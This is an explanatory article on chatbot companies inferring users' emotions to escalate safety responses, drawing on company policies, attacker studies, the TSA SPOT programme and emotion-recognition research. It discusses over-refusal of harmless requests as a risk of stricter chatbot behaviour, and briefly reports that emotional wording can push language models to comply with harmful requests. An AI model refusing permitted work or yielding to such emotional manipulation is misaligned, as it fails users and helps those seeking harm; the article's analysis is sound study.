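# Harms of Monitoring the Emotions of People Who Talk to AI Systems

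## What is affect-based monitoring of AI users?

Affect-based monitoring means inferring users' emotional states from what they write or say to an AI system, and acting on the inference. In psychology, *affect* means a person's emotional state or its outward expression, such as distress, anger or fear. Companies that run chatbots can respond mildly, by showing a crisis-line number, but they can also lock an account, write to a user's parents or report the user to the police. Much of the controversy is over how much an inferred mood should count towards those more serious steps.

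More than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Pillay's *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’* reported that two-thirds of regular AI users turn to a chatbot at least monthly for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal matters. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained the company's safeguards after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT in acute crises. A California court has since brought a number of mental-health lawsuits over ChatGPT into a single proceeding. A company that holds such conversations and ignores them is seriously at fault.

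The technical side of the practice is *emotion recognition*, software that assigns an emotion to a person from text, voice, face or other signals. It grew out of affective computing, a field that Rosalind Picard founded at MIT. Current language models make it simple to build. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built twenty-five emotion classifiers, each a written question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. The model first answers five broad questions about loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. It answers the twenty narrower questions, such as whether the user is seeking support, only if it answered yes to a related broad question.

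The team ran these classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading the chats. They expected some misclassification and treated the results as statistics about groups of users, not as precise descriptions of single conversations. A safety monitor can't rely on group statistics in this way because it has to act on individuals.

### Content, affect and intent

Take a message that someone might type late at night: "I hate my boss, I can't sleep, how do I get into his email?"

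The content of this message, meaning what the user asks for, is a request for help breaking into another person's account. The first two clauses are irrelevant to the content, and a cheerful user who asked the same thing should get the same answer. The last clause hardly matters for judging affect. The writer seems angry and worn out, and might welcome some help. Intent, meaning what the writer plans to do, is much harder to determine. She may want revenge, or she may think her boss is withholding wages and want proof. She may be his assistant and have lost a password he gave her, or she may be venting and soon forget the idea. The same words fit all of these possibilities. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, acknowledges this problem in conversations about suicide, where it finds users' intentions "often genuinely ambiguous".

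An angry person who wants access to someone's email looks more worrying than a calm one, so affect can seem like a useful clue when a request is ambiguous. OpenAI uses a version of this reasoning in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which argues that an ordinary or ambiguous request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or possible harmful intent. This reasoning assumes that people's distress is evidence of what their requests mean, which could be false.

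### Which signals companies use

Words are the best-documented signal. OpenAI's automated tools scan what users type and upload and what ChatGPT replies, according to the company's help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude's consumer app that looks for possible suicidal thoughts. According to Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm, the classifier is also meant to detect users who want to help someone else in distress, and fiction with suicide as a major theme.

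Monitoring also uses a newer signal, conversation history. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model now writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier chats that ChatGPT can use in later ones. The company says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

The evidence on voice is less clear. Google Cloud offers software developers an option called Affective Dialog, described in its guide *Configure Gemini capabilities*, with which a Gemini voice model tries to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expression. Google presents this as a way to shape replies, not as a safety screen. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its classifiers assess text, image and audio content in real time, which leaves open whether they assess tone of voice or only words. When Phang and colleagues studied ChatGPT's voice users, they ran their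 classifiers on text transcripts, so the classifiers did not assess tone.

As far as the public record shows, typing behaviour has been used to detect emotion only in laboratory research. *Keystroke dynamics* is the study of how a person types, including their rhythm. Lawyers may class such data as *biometric data*, a legal category for data about bodily or behavioural traits such as face or voice. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey of the field, describes one experiment that tried to recognise emotion from the way people entered a password, and another that combined 19 features from typing logs with an analysis of the words. Results conflict. *Early Detection of Mental Stress Using Advanced Neuroimaging and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews a study in which 79% of participants pressed the keys significantly harder under stress but typed no faster or slower. It also cites another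 researcher's finding that typing speed and key timing correlate only weakly with emotional change. *An Investigation into Keystroke Dynamics and Heart Rate Variability* (2021) notes that injury, tiredness and distraction also alter typing rhythm.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists typing rhythm in its public accounts of safety monitoring. OpenAI says its systems analyse "user content and behavior" but has not specified what "behavior" includes.

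### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI has published the fullest description of what happens after a signal appears, mainly in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The steps escalate roughly in order, though a case can skip some, and most cases presumably stop at the early ones.

Monitoring starts with an automated *classifier*, which Anthropic defines as a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations. The classifier produces a *flag*, an automated mark on a message or account that triggers a further step. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known ones. In the message about the boss, a classifier trained to detect computer intrusion might flag the last clause, while one like Phang and colleagues' "vulnerability" classifier, which looks for openness about struggles, might respond to the rest.

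The chatbot itself may then become stricter, without any human involvement. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said that it would send some chats with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would answer more conservatively when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, and would be able to end a chat by itself when someone seems to be fixating on violence.

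The risk at this step is *over-refusal*, a model's refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In late 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of benign requests on suicide and self-harm, but those were single invented messages with no earlier conversation to influence the response. Our late-night writer would probably get a refusal on the email and perhaps a question about work or sleep, which seems about right.

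OpenAI's trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern over time because, the company says, automated systems may find signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". A reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or escalate it for closer investigation. If the earlier messages are all about unpaid overtime, a sensible reviewer dismisses the case about the boss. But reviewers need time to read those messages, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

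According to its help page, OpenAI typically issues a warning or blocks a reply, and reserves bans for "egregious behavior". *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the October rules, the company may also temporarily pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several chats over violence. A ban for violence can extend to the same person's other accounts, and users can appeal.

Monitoring can also lead to alerts to someone other than the account holder. OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when its system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. Since July 2026, it also notifies them if it shuts the teenager's account over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

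*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a scheme that lets adults nominate their own contact. It applies when the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. Sleeplessness and a hated boss would not be enough on their own. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message with the general reason and no chat details. OpenAI concedes that the alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

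The highest level is *referral*, in which a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI does this when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, a standard the boss message does not come close to meeting. The company counted more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the figure came without a baseline.

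OpenAI has publicly described every step of its escalation process, but not what moves a person from one step to the next. Its October announcement did not define "warning signs" or give the number of chats ended or accounts paused or banned. Anthropic's self-harm protocol covers fewer steps: detection, a banner that points to crisis lines, and internal procedures for concerns that reach the company by other routes. Anthropic does not describe those procedures in detail.

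### Welfare use and enforcement use

*Welfare use* is monitoring meant to help the user, for example by showing a crisis line. *Enforcement use* is monitoring meant to stop or report the user as a possible threat to others. In August 2025, OpenAI's policy depended on who was in danger. Users who spoke of harming themselves got a supportive reply and a helpline, and the company said it was not referring them to the police, out of respect for their privacy. OpenAI referred users who seemed to be planning to harm someone else to reviewers, who could ban them and, if the threat was imminent, involve the police.

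That line separates the consequences of detection, but the same detector can serve both sides. A classifier produces only a label, such as "probable acute distress", and a rule written by the company decides what happens next. The same label can bring up a helpline under one rule and make a chatbot more suspicious under another. There is a good reason to use one detector for both purposes, because a man in despair may threaten to harm himself in one message and his wife in the next, and two systems that never share information could each miss half of the danger.

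OpenAI's safety summaries are an example of the overlap. They grew out of the company's work on recognising distress, and OpenAI uses them for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's own tests, which imitated high-risk situations across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI also reported that, in ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries do not make ordinary replies worse, but it does not measure how often harmless people get a summary. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

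OpenAI's public accounts tie bans and referrals to threatened or planned violence, not to moods, and the only use they describe for the summaries is to change ChatGPT's answers. But a user's mood could still lead to a flag indirectly. Suppose a summary recorded the late-night writer's anger and sleeplessness, which it should not do if OpenAI keeps to its "rare, high-risk" standard. A week later, she asks what time office buildings usually lock their doors. The question is unremarkable on its own, but read alongside the summary it could look like planning and be flagged because of her earlier mood.

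Users cannot tell how a given reading of their mood will be used. A *chilling effect* occurs when people say less, or do not seek help, because they believe they are being watched. It can occur even when the monitoring is meant only to help them.

### The vocabulary of error

Any screen of this kind makes mistakes, and the terms for them come from medical testing and statistics. A *false positive* is a harmless person whom the screen flags as dangerous, as our writer would be if she was only venting and the system flagged her. A *false negative* is a dangerous person, or one in danger, whom the screen does not flag. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the screen flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. The *base rate* is how common true cases are among everyone screened. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are true cases, so it is the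 measure that matters most to someone who has just been flagged.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the software, so a company can truthfully advertise a sensitive and specific classifier that is wrong about most of the people it flags. OpenAI's October announcement did not break down its referrals by outcome, so outsiders cannot estimate its precision even roughly. The company has promised "relevant data" in its first Community Safety Report, which is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026.

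## Does distress say anything about whether a user means harm?

Distress can help a company interpret an ambiguous request only if distressed people are more likely than others to mean harm. There is some evidence of this for a few severe kinds of distress and for one rare kind of violence, but hardly any for the ordinary anger and misery that people bring to chatbots every day.

### The case for treating emotion as a warning

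*Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) found that emotional wording can make language models more compliant with harmful requests. Someone who wants forbidden help therefore has a reason to sound upset, and a company has a reason to be wary of emotional pleas. But a model that would refuse a neutrally worded request can also refuse it when the user sounds desperate, without judging whether the desperation is real.

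Most of the case comes from studies of people who went on to kill. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI study, examined 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It drew almost entirely on police files, which included interviews with relatives, school and employment records, and the shooters' own writings. Two researchers separately coded each case on 104 variables, then settled their disagreements with a third.

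In the year before the attack, the shooters faced an average of 3.6 serious stressors, such as debt, trouble at work or a failing marriage. Some 62% appeared to be struggling with depression, anxiety, paranoia or something similar. The researchers could identify a grievance in 79% of cases, and it was usually personal. A third of the shooters resented something another person had done to them and 16% resented an employer's decision, while ideology and hate crime accounted for 3% each. The study also found that 56% had revealed to a third party, deliberately or not, that they might commit violence, which threat researchers call *leakage*.

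The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) uses public sources to examine 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020, each of which harmed at least three people. The researchers found that half of the attacks were motivated at least partly by a grievance. Of the 180 attackers, 93% had experienced a significant stressor in the previous five years and 77% in the previous year. A quarter had thought about suicide. Three-quarters had worried somebody beforehand, and the researchers examined the causes of that worry in detail for 125 of them. The most common causes were demeanour and mental state (73 attackers), followed by threats and disturbing statements (61) and physical violence (57).

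Some of these people were obviously distressed shortly before they attacked. In spring 2017, a hospital admitted a 21-year-old student who had suicidal thoughts and had been hearing voices that told him to die. It released him within hours, and five days later he stabbed four other students, killing one. Anyone reading his messages that week would have wanted somebody to step in.

Few of the attackers who threatened their eventual victims gave a time or place, so the U.S. Secret Service advises people not to wait for a specific threat when there are other warning signs. A company that responded only to explicit announcements of violence would miss most of the attackers in these files.

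### The missing comparison

Both studies examined the pasts of known attackers. They show what share of attackers were distressed, but monitoring users for danger requires knowing what share of distressed people attack. The first share can be high while the second is close to zero. Silver and colleagues compared attackers with the general population only on mental health and suicidal behaviour, and they warn readers not to treat the behaviours they describe as predictive. The U.S. Secret Service adds that most people who behave in these ways never commit targeted violence.

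The late-night writer's workplace grievance, anger and trouble sleeping all appear in the Secret Service's description of attackers, but they are also common among people who have had a bad job. The agency's list of stressors includes car accidents, the loss of a pet and poor marks at school, and it would be unusual for an adult to go five years without experiencing anything on it.

A sign is evidence of danger only to the extent that it is more common among attackers than among everyone else. The two studies include enough population figures to make this comparison roughly for mental health.

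Mental-health problems, broadly defined, hardly distinguish attackers from other people. About 58% of the attackers studied by the U.S. Secret Service had some mental-health symptoms before or during the attack, but government estimates suggest that more than half of all Americans will receive a psychiatric diagnosis in their lifetime. Silver and colleagues could confirm a diagnosis for only a quarter of the shooters they studied, though the records were inconclusive for another 37%. Drawing on earlier research into mental disorder and violence, they conclude that diagnosed mental illness is "not a very specific predictor of violence of any type".

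Severe symptoms distinguish attackers from the general population much better. Psychotic symptoms such as delusions or hallucinations affected 28% of the attackers in the U.S. Secret Service data, while around 3.5% of the population experiences a psychotic disorder. A third of the shooters in the FBI data (21 of 63) had thought about or attempted suicide in the year before the attack, while 4% of adults in a national survey reported serious thoughts of suicide in 2015. Both signs were about eight times as common among attackers.

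These ratios are crude. Symptoms are not the same as a disorder, and investigators who examine someone's life after a massacre will find things that a survey misses. The FBI team could also use only cases with detailed files, which were more likely than others to end in the shooter's suicide, and this probably raised the figure. But the files were inconclusive for 28 of the shooters, so the true share could be higher. A gap this large probably wouldn't disappear with better data. Still, mass attackers are so rare that, even after an eightfold increase, almost everyone who is suicidal or psychotic poses no such danger to other people. The U.S. Secret Service says that the vast majority of Americans with these conditions commit no crime or violence, and that the symptoms do not explain why the attacks occurred.

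The evidence on anger is thinner, even though anger looks like the most incriminating emotion. Other people had noticed worrying anger in 21 of the 63 shooters the FBI studied, far fewer than had leaked their intentions. There is no figure for the general population to compare this with, so these studies can't show whether an angry person is more likely than a calm one to attack, or how much more likely.

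The studies also cover only mass violence in one country. Their findings don't apply to the other kinds of harm that chatbot companies worry about, including fraud, stalking and computer intrusion. For example, they are not evidence that a furious employee is more likely than a cheerful one to misuse her boss's password.

### Who can change their tone

Another objection is that if a chatbot treats angry or despairing users with more suspicion, its screening will become less accurate as people learn about it. A man who is planning an attack can type calmly and still get the answer he wants, because the answer depends on what he asks. A woman who wants to talk about her despair may be unable to hide it, and if she does hide it, she gives up the help she came for. Calculating attackers will therefore drop out of the flagged group while distressed people stay in it, so the chatbot will miss more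 attackers and still flag harmless users.

The content of a request is harder for an attacker to hide than distress. He can disguise a question about a target, but the vaguer he makes it, the less useful the answer is likely to be.

This asymmetry matters only if attackers think about detection, and some do. One man in the U.S. Secret Service study looked up whether anyone monitors Google searches and what gun shops report to the authorities. Of the 22 shooters in the FBI study who threatened or confronted their targets, only three did so in writing or electronically. Silver and colleagues point out that a written threat tends to bring police and tighter security, which someone planning a shooting doesn't want.

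Moods can also lift before an attack without any pretence. Five of the attackers the Secret Service studied had changed for the better in some way, such as by becoming calmer or reaching out to people again. Friends and relatives of a former serviceman who killed 12 people at a bar in November 2018 had watched him grow angrier and more withdrawn over several years, but one friend had found him mellower more recently. A monitor that tracked his anger would have rated him a lower risk as the attack approached.

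One objection is that many violent people are impulsive and hide nothing. The U.S. Secret Service describes one man who attacked two hours after losing his truck-driving job, and 18% of attackers experienced their most recent stressor on the day of the attack. A man in that state is unlikely to edit his tone. Even people who plan for weeks often disclose their plans. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 in the FBI's study leaked their intentions, as did about half of the adults. One attacker in the Secret Service study described his plan online five days in advance, including whom he would target first.

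It is hard to tell from these sources how many attackers are impulsive. Silver and colleagues left out shootings that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that escalated, and the Secret Service counted only deliberate attacks. Of the 34 shooters in the FBI study whose planning time the researchers could establish, 26 had planned for at least a week. Impulsive violence is presumably more common in domestic and street assaults, which neither study set out to cover.

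The reply shows that many attackers make no effort to hide. But they very often revealed a plan, a threat or admiration for earlier killers, and a monitor can find those in the content without scoring anyone's mood. Mood would help most with vague remarks. One shooter the FBI studied had talked to a petrol-station clerk about killing "a family", and a listener might reasonably have used his manner to judge whether he meant it. In impulsive cases, a person may go from rage to violence within a couple of hours, which leaves little time for a human review and a referral. Whether the chatbot's own response calms the person down may matter more.

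### The airport precedent

The United States has tried to identify attackers at its airports by looking for signs of stress. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003. By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports.

Working in pairs, the officers watched the queue, exchanged a few words with passengers and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Their training covered 94 such signs and related indicators, and they had less than 30 seconds for the average passenger. Anyone who scored above a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and a "casual conversation", which together took about 13 minutes. The officers called in the police if a passenger scored above a second threshold or if they found something such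 as a forged passport. The design resembles OpenAI's escalation process.

Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) then reported in *Aviation Security* (2013) that the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007 and that the available evidence did not support its central idea. They looked at four reviews that pooled more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People who tried to spot deception from behaviour were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Of the 25 officers the auditors interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective, and referral rates differed significantly between airports.

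Over two years at 49 airports, officers picked out about 61,000 passengers for extra screening. They referred about 8,700 to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those first picked out. The recorded reasons for arrest included forged documents, immigration status, drugs, outstanding warrants and undeclared cash. The travel-news outlet Skift reported an earlier GAO count of 1,083 arrests in the programme's first four and a half years, none of them on terrorism charges. The lack of terrorism charges is weak evidence against the programme, because so few terrorists pass through airports that even a good screen might go years without catching one. TSA also told GAO that 50 to 60 cases had gone to other agencies, which looked for possible links to terrorism but rarely reported back.

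A 2011 study published by TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, found that SPOT caught more "high-risk" passengers than random selection did. The study counted people as high-risk if they had forged documents or seriously prohibited items, or if the police arrested them. But the officers knew which passengers came from the random sample, and that may have affected how they searched them. When GAO re-analysed the department's data on 41 of the signs, 18 were more common among high-risk passengers on at least one measure, and 20 were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. GAO considered the data too unreliable to show whether the signs identified high-risk passengers, though the programme was already running nationwide.

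The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It said that the auditors had used misleading statistics and overlooked unpublished research, and that studies of lying in other settings had little relevance to airports. It also argued that SPOT officers looked for signs of fear and stress to refer people for closer screening, and did not try to identify liars or terrorists. A chatbot company could defend a distress flag in the same way.

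GAO replied that the research included high-stakes settings, such as police interviews with an accused murderer, and that under TSA's own strategic plan, the programme was meant to find people who intended harm. GAO had the stronger argument, because screening frightened passengers more closely makes sense as a security measure only if they are more dangerous than other passengers, and many people at airports are afraid of flying or of missing their flight.

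TSA later cut the programme's funding and shortened its list to 36 indicators, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all 178 sources TSA had cited to support the new list. 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three of the 178 sources provided valid evidence, and they covered eight of the indicators.

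TSA abolished the separate job of behaviour detection officer in fiscal year 2017 and moved the staff into ordinary screening, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* testimony to Congress in 2019. But TSA continued to use behaviour detection. HSToday, a trade publication, reported that TSA began training screeners on the revised indicators in August 2017. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that screeners could still refer passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, and recommended closer checks against unlawful profiling.

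A chatbot monitor could read emotions better than TSA's airport officers did, because they judged strangers' faces and bodies at a glance, whereas it has the user's own words, sometimes months of them. GAO also noted more promising research on automated tools and on interviews with unexpected questions. But even software that recognised emotions such as fear perfectly would still have to infer intent from them, as TSA's programme did. GAO cited a 2008 study that JASON, a group of scientific advisers, did for the Defense Department. It found no scientific evidence for inferring people's future behaviour or intentions from signs of fear or nervousness.

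### What threat assessors look for

Police forces, schools and employers often use *behavioural threat assessment*, a method the Secret Service pioneered in the 1990s, to handle people whose behaviour worries them. Assessors start from something a person has said or done, rather than from a profile of a typical attacker. They then find out more about the circumstances and look for ways to reduce the risk, which may include treatment, help with a dispute or police action.

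The U.S. Secret Service includes mental-health symptoms and recent crises among the themes that assessors should explore, along with threats, past violence and access to weapons. Assessors also want to know whether the person has a target, has a plan, or has taken any steps to carry it out.

Attackers' preparations show why. In the FBI sample, 40 of the 63 shooters had a particular person or group in mind. Twenty-five had legally bought a gun for the attack, and another 22 already owned one. The U.S. Secret Service found public information about specific preparations for 53 of its 173 attacks. In 32 of them, the preparations involved the target, such as visiting the site or looking up police officers' addresses. In 29, they involved weapons, such as practising with one or trying to buy one. Other attackers drew up hit lists or studied police response times. Shortly before the attack, some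 sent farewell messages, gave away their belongings or stopped buying food for a pet.

These figures lack a comparison group too, and many harmless people buy rifles or look up an address. Even direct threats are a poor guide, since Silver and colleagues note that research has found no correlation between them and later targeted violence. But an attacker needs a weapon and a way to reach his victims, whether or not he sounds upset. The late-night writer's tone would be a reason to ask how she was, but to judge whether she meant harm, an assessor would want to know whether she had tried to log in to her boss's account, what she hoped to find there and whether she had ever threatened him.

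Relying on emotion can also make a dangerous person look safe. In the summer of 2019, a mother called her local police because her 21-year-old son had bought a semi-automatic rifle and she thought he was too immature and inexperienced to handle it. According to the family's lawyers, whose account the U.S. Secret Service relays, the officer asked about her son's emotional state, whether he was suicidal, whether he had made threats and why he wanted the gun. She had no concerns about any of these, so the officer explained that her son could legally own the rifle, and did not ask for his name. The son had also bought 1,000 rounds of ammunition, and that August he shot and killed 23 people at a superstore.

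## How well can software read emotion, and whom does it misread?

Software is now good at detecting emotional text and recognising people who openly describe a crisis. It is much less reliable at naming what the writer feels, and it wrongly labels people in some groups as angry far more often than people in others. Accuracy figures tend to hide these weaknesses because they usually measure agreement with outside observers, not with the person who had the emotion.

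### How an emotion classifier is built

Developers start with a list of emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic ones: joy, sadness, surprise, disgust, anger and fear. GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit posts, uses 27 emotion labels, plus "neutral".

Next, annotators read each text and tick the emotions they think it expresses. For GoEmotions, 82 annotators produced more than 211,000 sets of labels, according to Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli's *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026). Developers combine the annotators' votes, usually by majority, and train a model to predict the result. The trained model scores each new message for every emotion, and developers choose the threshold above which an emotion counts as present. A low threshold detects more angry people but also labels more calm people as angry.

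Developers can skip the training and ask a large language model whether a message sounds angry, much as Phang and colleagues did. They still need something to check the model's answers against, and they usually use annotators' labels for that too.

The annotators are rarely the people who wrote the texts. They tend to be crowd workers or members of the research team, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, so the "correct" label is a stranger's guess. One of their examples is the sentence "I love morning classes", which could be sincere or sarcastic. If the writer hates mornings but the annotators choose "joy", the scoring rewards a classifier that also outputs "joy" and penalizes one that detects the sarcasm.

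Annotators also disagree with one another. Researchers often measure this with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement they observe with the disagreement they would expect if people handed out the same labels at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the annotators agree no more than chance would predict. When three research assistants labelled 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. Fiction is unusually open to interpretation, and one assistant labelled only 184 passages, so some of the apparent disagreement came from missing labels.

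But Öhman and colleagues found related patterns in GoEmotions and in another large dataset. Some annotators apply more labels than others, and they draw the line between similar emotions in different places. They can also agree that an emotion is present but disagree about how strong it is. A majority vote removes most of this variation from the training data. If two annotators think a message is angry and the third thinks it is only sad, the message is labelled angry, with no record that a third of the annotators saw no anger.

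### The dispute over faces

Chatbot monitoring relies mainly on words, but much of the scientific argument about emotion recognition concerns faces. In the best-known review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett and colleagues concluded that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*). They were equally sceptical about scowls and frowns.

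Their main figures come from a statistical summary of 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, that looked at whether people's faces took on the expected shape, such as a scowl for anger, when they experienced an emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the expected expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31, so one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions. Barrett gave a similar figure for anger in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), saying that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. At that rate, software that looked for scowls would miss anger about three-quarters of the time.

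It would also flag people who scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Barrett and colleagues could not estimate the overall false positive rate because most of the studies did not report how often the expected expression appears without the emotion, which is a serious omission for a security screen.

Part of the problem is technical and will probably shrink. When faces were well lit and seen from the front, software matched expert coders on facial muscle movements more than 90% of the time, but in a 2017 competition with everyday photographs its accuracy fell below 83%. Newer systems may well do better, but measuring a scowl more precisely does not establish what the person feels.

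There is also no independent way to check what someone feels. According to Barrett and colleagues, no bodily or brain measurement reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. In anger, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. People can report how they feel, but some have emotions they are unaware of or cannot put into words, a difficulty psychologists call *alexithymia*. "Accuracy" in this field therefore always means agreement with somebody's judgement, and the person's own judgement is usually the best available.

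Faces still appear to carry some information about emotion. In an earlier version of the same statistical summary, people made the expected expression more often than chance would predict for every emotion except fear. The textbook expressions may also be too crude. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. This is good reason to think software could extract more from a face than a checklist of scowls and smiles would. But software that relies on a pattern that is clear across 45,000 videos can still misread a large share of the individuals in them.

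Even professional actors, who are trained to make feelings visible, varied widely in their expressions when they posed in response to detailed scenarios. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) found that they portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate consistency. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that research has relied too heavily on posed faces and has confused how an expression looks to others with what the person feels. Posed photographs are easier to read than the faces a system will encounter in use, so a high score on them does not show that the system will do as well there.

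### What the writers themselves report

Text avoids the problems of lighting and camera angle, and people can state their feelings in words. Two recent studies compared outsiders' readings of the emotions in a text with the writer's own.

Li and colleagues asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload posts from the past year and tick every emotion on the GoEmotions list that they thought each post expressed. This produced 729 posts. Each post was then labelled by three people who matched the poster's age group, gender and race, and by three who differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts, and the researchers combined their labels by majority vote.

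The models scored 0.40 on *F1*, which combines precision with sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. Annotators who resembled the author scored 0.32, and those who did not scored 0.28. Averaged across emotions, the models found about half of what the authors reported, and when the models assigned an emotion, the author agreed only 38% of the time.

The models therefore did better than people overall, though annotators who resembled the author matched or beat the models on grief and sadness. This makes it hard to argue that companies should replace their software with human readers. OpenAI's human reviewers see more of the conversation than these annotators did, and they judge danger rather than name emotions, but they are also reading a stranger's words.

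Everyone did well when a post used explicit language, such as "happy" or "thank you". The worst results came from posts with few verbal clues. One writer introduced a pet dove called Toki with only a smiley face and a note of its species, but had ticked love, excitement and optimism. Many other posts contained emotional language, but the writer had ticked "neutral". This second kind of error matters more for a safety monitor, because a person can write "I hate my boss" out of habit, without strong feeling.

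The test was harsh in some ways. With 28 labels to choose from, a reader who picked "joy" when the author had picked "excitement" was wrong, and many of the posts were Reddit replies shown without the rest of the discussion. A chatbot has the whole conversation, and its users may be more candid than people posting in public. The researchers also suspected that some authors had labeled their own posts carelessly. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones. Newer models would probably score higher on the same posts, but no model can detect a feeling that the text doesn't reflect at all. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race hardly helped.

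The other study, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), is closer to a chatbot conversation. Labat, Demeester and Hoste recruited 179 people, most aged 18 to 26, to play customers with a problem, such as a traveller contacting an airline. The participants typed to what appeared to be a chatbot, but a hidden person wrote its replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a happy, neutral or unhappy ending. Afterwards, the participants labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages.

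The outsiders agreed with one another moderately well, with an alpha of 0.61, but the average alpha between each outsider and the participants was only 0.21. Outsiders and participants therefore disagreed only about a fifth less than they would have with random labelling, even though the measure gives credit for partial matches.

Some emotions were easier to read than others. The outsiders agreed almost perfectly with one another about gratitude (0.96), which people usually put into words, but much less about anger (0.55) or fear (0.27). They agreed less with the participants themselves. Of the messages that either the participant or an outsider marked as angry, both marked only 23%. For fear, which a welfare monitor would particularly want to find, only the participant marked the message in more than 70% of cases.

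These people were acting, which probably made the gap wider. Someone pretending to be furious with an airline may type angry words in a cheerful mood. The conversations also predate ChatGPT's release, and people's habits with chatbots may have changed since. I would not read 0.21 as an estimate of how badly a current chatbot misreads its users. The contrast between 0.61 and 0.21 is more important, because it shows that outsiders can largely agree with one another and still not agree with the person they are describing. A company could test its classifier against careful annotators, get a respectable score and still be badly wrong about its users' feelings.

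### What language models do pick up

Language models do more than spot words like "furious" and "devastated", which is roughly all that older emotion software did. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested six small open models on 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photograph and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. A program that counted emotion words found none in most of these scenes. Another 96 scenes covered the same topics without the emotion.

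Keeman trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on the models' internal activity instead of questioning the models. The study reports the results as *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen emotional scene scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 1.000 in all six models, which means they separated the two kinds of scene perfectly. A further check with vivid but neutral stories ruled out the possibility that the probes were responding to rich description.

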